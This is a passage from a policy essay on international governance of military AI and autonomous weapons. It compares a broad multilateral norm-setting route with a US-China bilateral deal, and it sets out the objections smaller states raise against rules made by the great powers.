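The alternative is for most countries to agree on a norm first and count on it to influence the great powers. The evidence for this approach is mixed. The United States changed its vote on military AI within a year, which shows that a large majority influences its policy far less than a change of president does, although a later president could change the vote back. On 4 December, the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges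 nuclear nations* (2026).

Talks among a wider group of countries have produced the only detailed draft on autonomous weapons, and the landmine treaty shows that a norm can affect countries that reject it. The wider talks look like the better route for these weapons at present, mainly because Washington and Beijing have offered so little in their bilateral talks. The two routes can also help each other. If the two governments published an agreed definition of human involvement, the experts in Geneva could use it, and Russia would find it harder to argue that the idea was too vague for a treaty.

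Smaller states object to a rule that begins with a private bargain between presidents. They worry that the great powers will ban whatever they do not need, keep the weapons they want and expect everyone else to comply. They have reason to worry, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to pursue disarmament, and all five still have them more than half a century later. India never joined the treaty and still calls for universal, non-discriminatory disarmament rules.

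Smaller states may also face these weapons first. People in Sudan have more immediate reason to worry about cheap autonomous drones than people in Washington, but Sudan was not at the Shenzhen talks. A rule about "major" military actions, the word Bessent used, could leave out the small strikes most likely to kill smaller states' citizens.

The objection is weaker where the great powers limit only themselves. Brazil loses nothing if the United States and China promise each other to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. For autonomous weapons, the two governments could bring an agreed text to Geneva as a proposal that others could amend. Brazil could then ask for protection against weapons that target people, but Russia would have another chance to block the entire text.
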